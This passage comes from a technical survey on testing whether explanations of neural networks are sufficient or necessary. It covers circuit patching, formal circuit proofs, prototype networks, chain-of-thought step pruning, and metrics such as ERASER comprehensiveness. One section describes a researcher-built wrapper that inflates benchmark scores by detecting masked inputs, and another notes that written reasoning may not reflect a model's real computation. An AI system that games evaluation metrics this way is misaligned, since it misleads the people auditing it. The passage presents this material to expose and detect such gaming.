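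These steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many explanations there are. Building the circuit takes the most computation, since it can be exponentially larger than the original network. Darwiche and Hirth state that compilation works for some types of neural networks, and their theory assumes binary features. The method therefore suits small tables better than images.

Adding one contrastive explanation takes much less computation than listing every abductive explanation. A solver can start with all features free and try fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed if the prediction can still change. Like the deletion algorithm, this takes one query per feature. By the hitting-set duality, the features left free include at least one from every abductive explanation, so they give partial information about the alternatives without listing them. In the three-input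 network, the abductive explanation {3} and the contrastive explanation {1,3} together show that feature 1 plays a part, but they don't show that feature 2 does too.

One contrastive explanation can still miss the bias an auditor is looking for. Bob has two contrastive explanations, and only the one that combines his gender and hometown shows the bias. The other consists of his grades alone. Image methods that test a single mask value need an extra condition to guarantee that sufficient and necessary explanations overlap. Kelly and Chockler prove that every sufficient explanation shares pixels with every necessary one if the classifier is monotonic. This guarantee doesn't cover a network that changes its answer from "ladybug" to "eft" when more of the ladybug becomes visible.

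A tool can also show a single explanation, chosen by a stated preference such as the fewest features, the widest coverage, or features that the user understands. The deletion algorithm can follow a preferred order of features without extra computation, but finding the smallest set can be intractable. Stating the preference tells users why they see this explanation but does not show them the others.

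There are also reasons to omit these features. Cooper and Amgoud say explanations should be concise because people can process only a limited amount of information, and a single sufficient set fully answers some questions. If Lisa asks whether the college had legitimate grounds to admit her, "good grades and a passed exam" is a complete answer, even if there were other grounds. A doctor deciding whether to send a scan for urgent review may need to see only one real haemorrhage. But treating the patient requires finding every haemorrhage, and a refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs a contrastive explanation.

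Bharti and colleagues leave user studies of their masks to future work, so their experiments don't show which kind of mask would be more useful to a doctor.

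## Applying the tests to internal components and reasoning steps

The explanations so far consist of input features such as pixels and words, but the same tests work for any unit that one can keep or replace while a model runs. Researchers have applied them to parts of a network, to similarities between an image and learned examples, and to the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

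| Unit | Test | What stays | What replaces the rest | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a network | sufficiency | the chosen parts | a constant, or values from other inputs | the chosen parts reproduce the output under these replacements |
| Similarity to a learned example | sufficiency | the reported similarities | every value the reported ones allow | any image with these similarities gets the same class |
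| Reasoning step | necessity | the question and earlier steps | a different step and a new continuation | the step affects how often the reasoning succeeds |

### Circuits and their backups

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that supposedly performs a particular task. The parts can be neurons, the filters of a convolutional network or the attention heads of a language model. Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by leaving it intact and overwriting (*patching*) the outputs of all other parts. They test whether it is necessary by patching only the circuit's outputs.

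The three-input network has two parts, the ReLU unit and the direct connection from feature 3. At (1,1,1), replacing either part's output with 0 gives a score of 0.5. Each part is therefore sufficient and neither is necessary, like the feature sets {1,2} and {3}.

Internal parts raise a problem that input features don't, because disabling one part can change another's output. Suppose a network's score is $A + B - 0.5$, where part $A$ outputs 1 on the input of interest and part $B$ outputs $\max(0, 1 - A)$. In the original run, $B$ outputs 0 and $A$ alone makes the score positive. Replacing $A$'s output with 0 raises $B$'s output to 1, so the score stays at 0.5. $A$ therefore looks unnecessary, and $B$, a backup, passes the sufficiency test even though it contributed nothing originally.

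Disabling both parts lowers the score to −0.5, which shows that the network needs at least one of them. Disabling $A$ while holding $B$ at its original value of 0 also gives −0.5. The theory of actual causality, from an earlier section, allows this second test, which shows that $A$ produced this output, whereas disabling $A$ alone shows that $A$ was not necessary for it.

### Circuits with proven guarantees

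Most circuit searches test candidates on a limited number of inputs with a fixed type of patching. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's. They define two properties:

- A circuit is *input-robust* if this holds for every input in a region, such as small balls around a few images, while fixed values replace the other parts.
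- A circuit is *patching-robust* if this holds on each of a few chosen inputs, while the other parts take any values that they could have on some input in a region.

A verifier normally analyses one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into a larger one. To prove input robustness, they give both parts the same input and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. To prove patching robustness, they give the two parts different inputs and fill in the values of the circuit's missing components from the full network.

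For classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compare only the score of the correct class. A certified circuit matches that score to within δ but could still give another class a higher score, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the circuit makes the same prediction, unlike the proofs for input features in earlier sections.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate four kinds of minimal circuit with a small network that has two binary inputs and six parts. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Part $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$. Parts $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output 1 when the two inputs differ, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel out, so the network always outputs $x_2$. A circuit works if it still outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs when the outputs of the other parts are replaced with 0.

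| Type | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some particular part breaks it | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ |
| locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | $\{v_1\}$ |

(Hadad and colleagues' own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, but removing any one of its parts breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

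The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ shows why testing single removals is not enough to establish that a circuit is minimal. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit because it leaves the other copy of $x_1$ uncancelled, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works by itself. This cannot happen with robustly sufficient feature sets, because adding a feature never makes such a set insufficient, whereas adding $v_2$ to the working circuit $\{v_1\}$ breaks it.

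Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit that is both input-robust and patching-robust stays so when parts are added, under two conditions. First, the region for patching must contain the region for inputs. Second, if some parts take their values from one allowed input and the rest from another, some allowed input must produce exactly that combination. A part added to the circuit then takes its true value, which was already one of the allowed replacements. The larger circuit can therefore produce only outputs that the smaller one could, so a single pass of the deletion algorithm returns a subset-minimal circuit.

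The mixing condition is hard to satisfy. In the six-part network, $v_2$ and $v_3$ always agree, so no input gives one of them 0 and the other 1. Parts of trained networks are often correlated too, and subset-minimality isn't guaranteed for a network that violates the condition.

When adding parts to a circuit never breaks it, the hitting-set duality also applies to circuits. A *blocking set* is a set of parts whose removal breaks every circuit, and the smallest set that shares a part with every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Blocking sets also reveal backups. In the earlier example, $\{A, B\}$ is a blocking set, but neither $A$ nor $B$ is a blocking set on its own, so a search that disables only one part at a time would miss it.

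Hadad and colleagues tested three image classifiers and TaxiNet, a network that estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. For each group of three inputs, they removed parts one at a time, replacing them with zeros. They checked the tolerance either on those inputs alone or, with the verifier, on small balls around them. The table shows the circuits' sizes and how many of those found by sampling were input-robust.

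| Network | Parts in total | Parts kept, sampling | Input-robust, sampling | Parts kept, proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The search with proofs kept only circuits that passed this robustness test, so all of its circuits were robust. The failures of the sampled circuits are more informative. They result partly from the search method, which keeps removing parts as long as the difference stays below δ on three inputs. The final circuit may be close to this limit, so a small change in the input can push the difference over it. Sampling took less than half a second, and proving robustness added only one to three parts to the circuit on average.

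In the experiment on patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or average values passed the stricter test. The certified circuits for CIFAR-10 kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, which hardly narrows down where the computation happens. But even the ordinary search with zeros kept 65.1 filters in this experiment, compared with 16.5 in the earlier one, so the two experiments must have used different settings.

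For each of 50 MNIST images, Hadad and colleagues also looked for blocking sets of up to three parts. These give a lower limit on the size of any certified circuit. In some runs, the deletion algorithm's circuit matched that limit, which proves that it was the smallest possible. A faster search using only a logarithmic number of queries returned larger circuits.

The searches treated each whole filter as one part, so each network had at most 72 parts. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers still work poorly on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Proofs of this kind therefore seem infeasible for current language models, and claims about those models' circuits rely on sampled tests.

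### Similarities to learned examples

Some image classifiers compare parts of an image with *prototypes*, which are patches of training images that the network has learned to treat as typical of a class. ProtoPNet, the best known, scores each prototype by its closest match anywhere in the image, then adds up the scores with different weights for each class. Its explanation usually lists the ten highest-scoring prototypes.

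Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that such a list may not be sufficient for the prediction. In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
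| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The weighted sums are 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". If the explanation lists only the top prototype, the user learns that the royal beak scored 8 and that no other prototype scored higher. But an image with scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 also fits this description, and its sums are 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal".

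Listing the top two prototypes is enough to guarantee the prediction "royal". This fixes the royal beak at 8 and the emperor neck patch at 3, so each of the others can score at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal crests score 0. The sums are 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so the prediction holds. The neck patch counts against the prediction, but the explanation must include it because no unlisted prototype can score higher than it does.

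Soria and colleagues call such a sufficient set an *abductive latent explanation*. It is "latent" because it concerns the network's internal representation of the image. The guarantee covers every combination of scores within the limits, even those no image could produce, so the explanation may be longer than necessary. But the network assigns the same class to every image that fits it.

The distances between prototypes give tighter limits. If an image patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. Soria and colleagues add pairs of patches and prototypes until such limits guarantee the prediction, then try to remove each pair again. This requires no solver, but as with FAME, the result may not be truly minimal, because a pair stays whenever the limits cannot guarantee the prediction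 without it.

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets. The number of top prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction averaged 8.8 on MNIST, 24.9 on photographs of cars and 239 on photographs of birds. They conclude that nearly all of the original ten-prototype explanations are misleading, but the averages don't quite show this, since a few very long explanations can raise an average. For example, the average for correctly classified cars was only 12.3. The distance limits shortened the CIFAR-10 explanations from an average of 41.4 prototypes to 8.7 pairs, but the bird explanations needed more than 10,000 pairs.

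Wrong predictions needed longer explanations, averaging 140.6 prototypes for misclassified cars and 352 for misclassified birds. Carter and colleagues, by contrast, found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets of pixels. The difference may arise because a proof has to rule out every alternative, which is harder when another class scores almost as high. Carter and colleagues' test used only one replacement for the other pixels, so a small subset can pass it more easily.

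The length of an explanation also depends on the network's design. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks that measure similarity differently. One of these is PIP-Net, in which each patch's similarities to all prototypes add up to 1, so a reported similarity of 0.9 means that none of the others can exceed 0.1. PIP-Net also gives most prototypes a weight of zero for any given class, which leaves fewer scores to constrain. On photographs of pets, its shortest explanations averaged 30 prototypes, compared with 99 for ProtoPNet, although the two networks were almost equally accurate. On the bird photographs, the averages were 18 and 314. For two other designs, however, the distance-based methods ran out of time on the bird photographs.

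These explanations are easier to read than lists of pixels only if people can tell what a prototype represents. The penguin example includes labels to help the reader, but a real network shows only the training patch. The proof guarantees the prediction for given similarities, but a person may not see the same resemblance.

### Which reasoning steps matter

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) used Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to assess how well GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 reason. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply these probabilities to individual steps to remove the ones that a solution doesn't need.

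Their method first checks that the whole chain leads to the correct answer. If it does, the method tests each step $s_t$ in turn:

1. Keep the question and the steps before $s_t$.
2. Have a language model write a different step in its place, followed by a new continuation that doesn't repeat the original reasoning.
3. Repeat this $k$ times, and have a second model score each new chain between 0 and 1.
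4. Keep $s_t$ if one minus the average score exceeds a threshold.

The step's estimated PNS is therefore

$$\text{PNS}(s_t) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V(\text{chain}_i)$$

where $V$ is the score. If the new chains usually fail, the estimate is high and the step stays.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples is the question "Compute 99² + 99 + 1 in your head". Suppose a chain begins by calculating that 99² is 9,801. A model that has to replace this step might instead rewrite 99² + 99 as 99 × 100 and still reach 9,901. If it does so in eight of ten attempts, and the second model scores successful chains 1 and failed ones 0, the step's PNS is 0.2. The original solution used the step, but the model could reach the answer without it, much like a network with a backup part. The estimate depends on which model writes the replacements, because a stronger one will find other routes more often.

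The formula also assumes that the original chain always gives the correct answer. Suppose it does so 80% of the time, and the altered chain 40% of the time. The PNS could then be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how often both succeed or fail together, but the formula gives 0.6. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) makes the probabilities computable by assuming *monotonicity*, which here means that altering the step never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The PNS would then be 0.4. Yu and colleagues check the original chain only once, which doesn't show that it always succeeds. Their score also depends on a second model's judgment of whether each new chain is coherent, so it doesn't measure only whether the answer is right.

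On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing low-scoring steps shortened one model's reasoning chains from 114 to 27 tokens on average and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. But the method uses the correct answer to decide which chains to process, so this doesn't show that a model would do as well when the correct answer isn't available.

A fairer test is to train models on the shortened chains and give them new problems. Yu and colleagues did this with 1,229 chains, which people had also checked by hand. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

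| Model | Before training | Trained on full chains | Trained on shortened chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4%, 1,442 tokens | 81.6%, 1,457 tokens | 78.2%, 912 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 84.6%, 1,325 tokens | 82.8%, 1,446 tokens | 91.7%, 1,041 tokens |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8%, 1,744 tokens | 59.8%, 2,043 tokens | 86.7%, 1,031 tokens |

The shortened chains made all three models more concise and more accurate. The accuracy gains ranged from slight to clear, and the first model gained more accuracy from the full chains. The models are small, and the results don't show whether another sensible way of shortening chains would have worked as well as PNS. Giving models shortened chains as examples in the prompt usually worked too, but it lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.0% to 81.2%.

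Ma and colleagues point out that this approach depends on units one can change directly, such as words or steps, whereas TimePNS intervenes on hidden factors. Neither method provides a proof.

### A step's effect is not a report of the computation

A high PNS shows that replacing a step often makes the reasoning fail, but not that the step describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model writes "99² is 9,801 because (100 − 1)² = 10,000 − 200 + 1" and then copies 9,801 into the next line. A wrong number would change the answer, so the step matters, but the model may have recalled the square and added the derivation afterwards.

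Conversely, a reasoning step can describe the computation accurately and still have a PNS near zero. If the model computes the same number internally regardless of what it has written, replacing the step doesn't change the answer.

Some of Yu and colleagues' experiments are even further from testing the original computation, because one model wrote the chain and another wrote the replacements. These experiments measure how much a step helps a different model continue the text. The results are useful for producing good training examples, but they provide little evidence about what happened inside the model that wrote the chain.

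To find out whether the model used the derivation, one would have to intervene on its internal activations, for example by disabling the parts that seem to perform the subtraction while leaving the written text unchanged. Backup parts could hide the effect of this intervention too, so one would also have to disable parts in groups or hold the possible backups at their original values.

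## Checking an explanation before relying on it

Users often receive an explanation as a list of features or a highlighted image, with no account of how the tool tested it. Anyone who can run the network can do most of the checks below. Their order matters because a problem in an early check can make later results meaningless.

1. Write out the exact claim: the network, the input, the output that should stay the same, and the values that the other features may take. If the tool doesn't specify a replacement rule, the claim is incomplete.
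2. Run the same test on the empty set and on random sets of the same size. If they pass about as often as the explanation does, the test is too easy, and passing it is no evidence for the chosen features.
3. Repeat the test with another replacement rule, such as blurring pixels instead of blacking them out. If the set now fails, the original claim may still be true, but only for the original rule. One possible cause is that the network responds oddly to unfamiliar inputs.
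4. Search for a counterexample, using a verifier if the network is small enough and an attack on the free features otherwise. A single counterexample disproves a claim about every completion. For a claim about probability, count how often the prediction changes.
5. Try to drop each feature. If the prediction still holds without a feature, the set doesn't need it, and its presence is no evidence that the network uses it.
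6. Replace the features in the explanation and keep everything else. If the class stays the same, the rest of the input was enough under this replacement, and changing the listed features may not change the decision.
7. Look for a sufficient set that shares no feature with the explanation. If there is one, the explanation gives only one of several grounds for the prediction.
8. If a trained network selected the features, test for encoding. One sign is that the selected features reveal the answer to the network trained alongside the selector but not to a separately trained one.

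Random draws in step 4 can miss rare counterexamples. If 300 independent draws all keep the prediction, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of draws would change it, because at a failure rate of 1% the probability of 300 passes in a row is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But if 20 binary features are free and the prediction changes only when all of them are 0, only about one random draw in a million produces that case. A verifier would find it if given enough time.

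The random sets in step 2 need the same number of features as the explanation. This is easy to get wrong for text because some tools return single words and others return pairs of words or pairs of phrases, so the "top three" items can contain very different amounts of text. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) therefore compares all three types at the same number of distinct tokens and matches its random baseline to the average number.

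When the claim covers every completion, one solver query can show whether step 7 will find a sufficient set disjoint from the explanation. The query checks whether all the features outside the explanation are sufficient together, because a disjoint sufficient set exists exactly when they are. If so, the deletion algorithm can reduce them to a second abductive explanation. Otherwise, there may still be other explanations that overlap with the first, as with Greg, the college applicant, whose two explanations both include the exam.

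An abductive explanation is unique if and only if all its features are necessary in the logical sense. Checking this takes one query per feature, in which only that feature is allowed to vary.

### The checks on the three-input network

Suppose a tool reports that {3} explains the positive prediction at (1,1,1), and that the prediction holds for all values of features 1 and 2 from 0 to 1.

| Check | Result |
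|---|---|
| Empty set, zeros elsewhere | the score is −0.5, so the test can fail |
| Other single features, zeros elsewhere | {1} and {2} both score −0.5 and fail |
| Second rule, random binary draws | {3} always keeps the prediction, compared with 75% for {1} or {2} and 62.5% for the empty set |
| Counterexample | none exists, because the score is at least 0.5 |
| Drop feature 3 | (0,0,0) scores −0.5, so feature 3 has to stay |
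| Replace feature 3 with 0 | (1,1,0) scores 0.5, so the prediction stays positive |
| Disjoint sufficient set | {1,2} |

The set {3} passes every sufficiency check, but the last two rows show that the prediction doesn't depend on it. No trained selector was involved, so there is no encoding to test.

The second rule needs some thought. Setting every free feature to 0.5 would have been a less useful test, because {1} and {2} also pass it.

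### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers usually evaluate explanation methods with scores averaged over many inputs. The two most common scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the words that support each label. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the tokens in the explanation. The scores are

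$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = p(x) - p(R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R) = p(x) - p(x \setminus R)$$

Here $p(R)$ is the probability of the same class when only the explanation remains, and $p(x \setminus R)$ is its probability after deleting the explanation. A good explanation should have a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. "Sufficiency gap" is a clearer name for the sufficiency score, since a *low* value indicates sufficiency. Some later papers reverse this score's sign, so readers need to check whether lower or higher is better.

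Many methods rank tokens instead of selecting a set, so the result depends on where one cuts the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average each score over several sizes. For comprehensiveness, the average is

$$\frac{1}{|B| + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \big[\,p(x) - p(x \setminus R_k)\,\big]$$

where $R_0$ is empty and $R_1$ to $R_5$ contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, so $|B| = 5$. Averages of this kind go by the name AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

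The normalised versions compare each score with the effect of removing everything. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) sets out their formulas. With $g_0 = \max(0,\, p(x) - p(\text{empty input}))$, they simplify to

$$1 - \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(R))}{g_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus R))}{g_0}$$

Higher is now better for both scores. If the network is as confident on an empty input as on the full input, $g_0$ is 0 and the scores are undefined. Testing the empty set also reveals this problem.

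The *soft* versions don't need a cutoff between important and unimportant tokens. They mask part of each token's internal vector, and the token's importance score determines how much. A token with an importance of 0.7 keeps about 70% of its vector in the sufficiency test and loses about 70% in the comprehensiveness test. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds because deleting whole tokens can give inaccurate scores, and it describes the soft versions as more accurate. But a soft score evaluates the importance values, so it can't confirm that a particular set of words is sufficient.

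### A worked example

To compute these scores for the three-input network, we use a sigmoid function to convert its outputs of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 into probabilities of 0.818, 0.622 and 0.378. With a baseline of zeros, keeping only feature 3 gives the input (0,0,1) and a probability of 0.622, so the sufficiency gap is 0.818 − 0.622, or 0.195 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. Removing feature 3 gives (1,1,0), which has the same probability, so comprehensiveness is also 0.195. Removing all three features lowers the probability by 0.440, and the normalised scores are calculated from this drop.

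| Set | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 0.440 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.44 |
| {3} | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| {1,2} | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 0.195 | 0.440 | 0.56 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 0.440 | 1 | 1 |

The set {3} guarantees the class, but its gap is still well above zero. Its comprehensiveness is positive even though removing feature 3 leaves the class unchanged. Both scores measure confidence and neither penalizes size, so the whole input scores best.

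Averaged over sizes 0 to 3, the sufficiency gap is 0.208 for the ranking 3, 1, 2 and 0.269 for the ranking 1, 2, 3. In this case, the ranking that starts with the feature that is sufficient alone correctly gets the better average.

Comparing averages between networks is less safe. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the best and worst possible averages depend on the network. In the "or" network from the first section, even the worst ranking has an average gap of 0.208, which is the best any ranking can achieve in the original network. *Normalized AOPC* corrects for these limits, but this takes a lot of computation.

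### Why a low sufficiency gap proves little

A raw gap can be misleading, as DeYoung and colleagues' own results show. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, random rankings had a nearly perfect average gap of 0.005, better than attention weights (0.022) and gradients (0.031). On e-SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, LIME's gap of 0.389 looks poor, but it was the best of the four and an improvement on the 0.487 for random rankings. The BoolQ network was bad at its task (an F1 score of 0.471), and removing words may have had little effect because it had learned little from them.

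Random rankings can score well on comprehensiveness too. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT on reviews of musical instruments and tested it on reviews of groceries, random rankings had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for attention weights and 0.25 for another method, DeepLift. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each result by that of a random baseline, so only values above 1 are better than random.

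The gap is also an unreliable sign of whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, a fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction with a gap of only 0.02, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves it unchanged with a gap of 0.39. Gaps can also be negative, so large changes in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged over many texts. Sun and colleagues avoid these problems by counting how often the class changes.

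### Raising the scores without improving the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised both scores while leaving the network's predictions and explanations on ordinary texts almost entirely unchanged. They trained a second network to recognise whether an input is a full text, only the words of an explanation, or a text without those words. A wrapper then picks the output:

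- For a full text, it returns the original network's answer.
- For an explanation alone, it gives the predicted class a probability of 1.
- For a text without its explanation, it gives that class a probability of 0.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. If the sign of sufficiency is reversed so that higher is better, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to $p(R) - p(x \setminus R)$, which can't exceed 1. The wrapper raised the average sum over four methods from 0.14 to 0.78. Even randomly chosen words reached 0.77 with the wrapper, while LIME reached only 0.37 without it. The F1 score stayed at 92.4 throughout.

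The wrapper changes how the system responds to masked text, so the experiment doesn't show that cheating is possible with a fixed network. The selected words are in fact sufficient for the wrapped system under ERASER's deletion rule. The danger is greatest when the same company supplies the network and the explanations. Repeating the test with natural-looking replacements would probably reveal the manipulation, because the wrapper would treat those inputs as full texts.

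Hsia and colleagues also add to the evidence that EVAL-X, the separately trained judging network, can miss encoding. They describe two simple ways to encode the label, and EVAL-X gives both the best possible scores.

For images, the usual tests are *insertion* and *deletion*. Insertion reveals pixels in order of importance, and a larger area under the curve of class probabilities indicates a better explanation. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and a smaller area is better. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, built SHAPE to challenge these tests. It hides random parts of an image with 6,000 masks and scores each pixel by the average change in class probability when that pixel is hidden. Many of the resulting maps are scattered blotches that people can't interpret.

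SHAPE nevertheless beat Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on both tests for all three networks. On ResNet101, it scored 0.844 on insertion and 0.088 on deletion, compared with 0.687 and 0.174 for Grad-CAM. On the other two networks, it scored about the same as RISE, an established method. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the tests are unreliable without human judgment.

That conclusion seems too strong, because an unreadable map can still describe a network correctly. SHAPE is also closer to RISE than its description as an adversarial method suggests. RISE scores a pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. With the same masks, the overall average is the same for every pixel, so a high average when the pixel is visible means a low one when it is hidden. So if masking only lowers the probability, both methods rank the pixels in the same order, and any difference in their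 scores comes from the mask settings and sampling. The experiment does show that good insertion and deletion scores don't guarantee an explanation that people can use.

### When the scores disagree

Researchers still rely heavily on these scores. *CID* (2025), for example, uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness to support its claim to be more faithful than three other methods. But one method can do better than another on one score and worse on the other. Sun and colleagues found that single words did better on comprehensiveness, while pairs of phrases did better on sufficiency.

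*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a small example in which a different explanation does best on each of three measures. The model has four binary features and outputs 20 when all are 1. Setting features 1 to 4 to zero one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. One measure, *infidelity*, is the average squared difference between these drops and the importance values that the explanation assigns. The other two measures use only the top two features.

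| Importance values | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | {1,2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | {2,3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | {3,4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The top row predicts every single-feature change perfectly, but its top two features are the worst set on both other measures. The model is fairly ordinary, since its score never falls when a feature is switched on. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures test different claims, so none is the single correct measure of faithfulness. Some measures also suit particular methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one common test checks whether the importance values add up to the change in the output, which some methods guarantee for every input.

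The choice can have practical consequences. When US lenders refuse credit, they must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that selects the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit use figure were an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

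An average score can also hide differences between groups. Dhaini and colleagues tested six explanation methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. All six methods could show significant differences between the male and female versions, even when the models had been trained only on unbiased data. Anyone who relies on explanations for several groups should therefore check each group's scores separately.

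### What to report with an explanation

Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind an evaluation together with the reasons for them. For credit refusals, they favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why this applicant fell short. For a set of features, a useful report includes:

- the network and its version, the input, and the output that should stay the same
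- the domain of the features, or the radius ε and the measure of distance
- the replacement rule, and the results under at least one other rule
- whether the evidence is a proof or a sample, with any features the verifier couldn't settle or the number of draws and failures
- the size of the set, and how often the empty set and random sets of that size pass
- the order in which the search tried to remove features, and whether it looked for the smallest set
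- any other sufficient sets, how thoroughly the search looked for them, and whether replacing the reported set changes the class

A complete report for the three-input network is short: "At (1,1,1), feature 3 guarantees a positive prediction for all values of features 1 and 2 from 0 to 1. The proof is that the ReLU term is never negative. The search tried to remove features in the order 1, 2, 3. The empty set, feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone are not sufficient, so feature 3 alone is the smallest sufficient set. Features 1 and 2 together also guarantee the prediction, so changing only feature 3 cannot reverse it."
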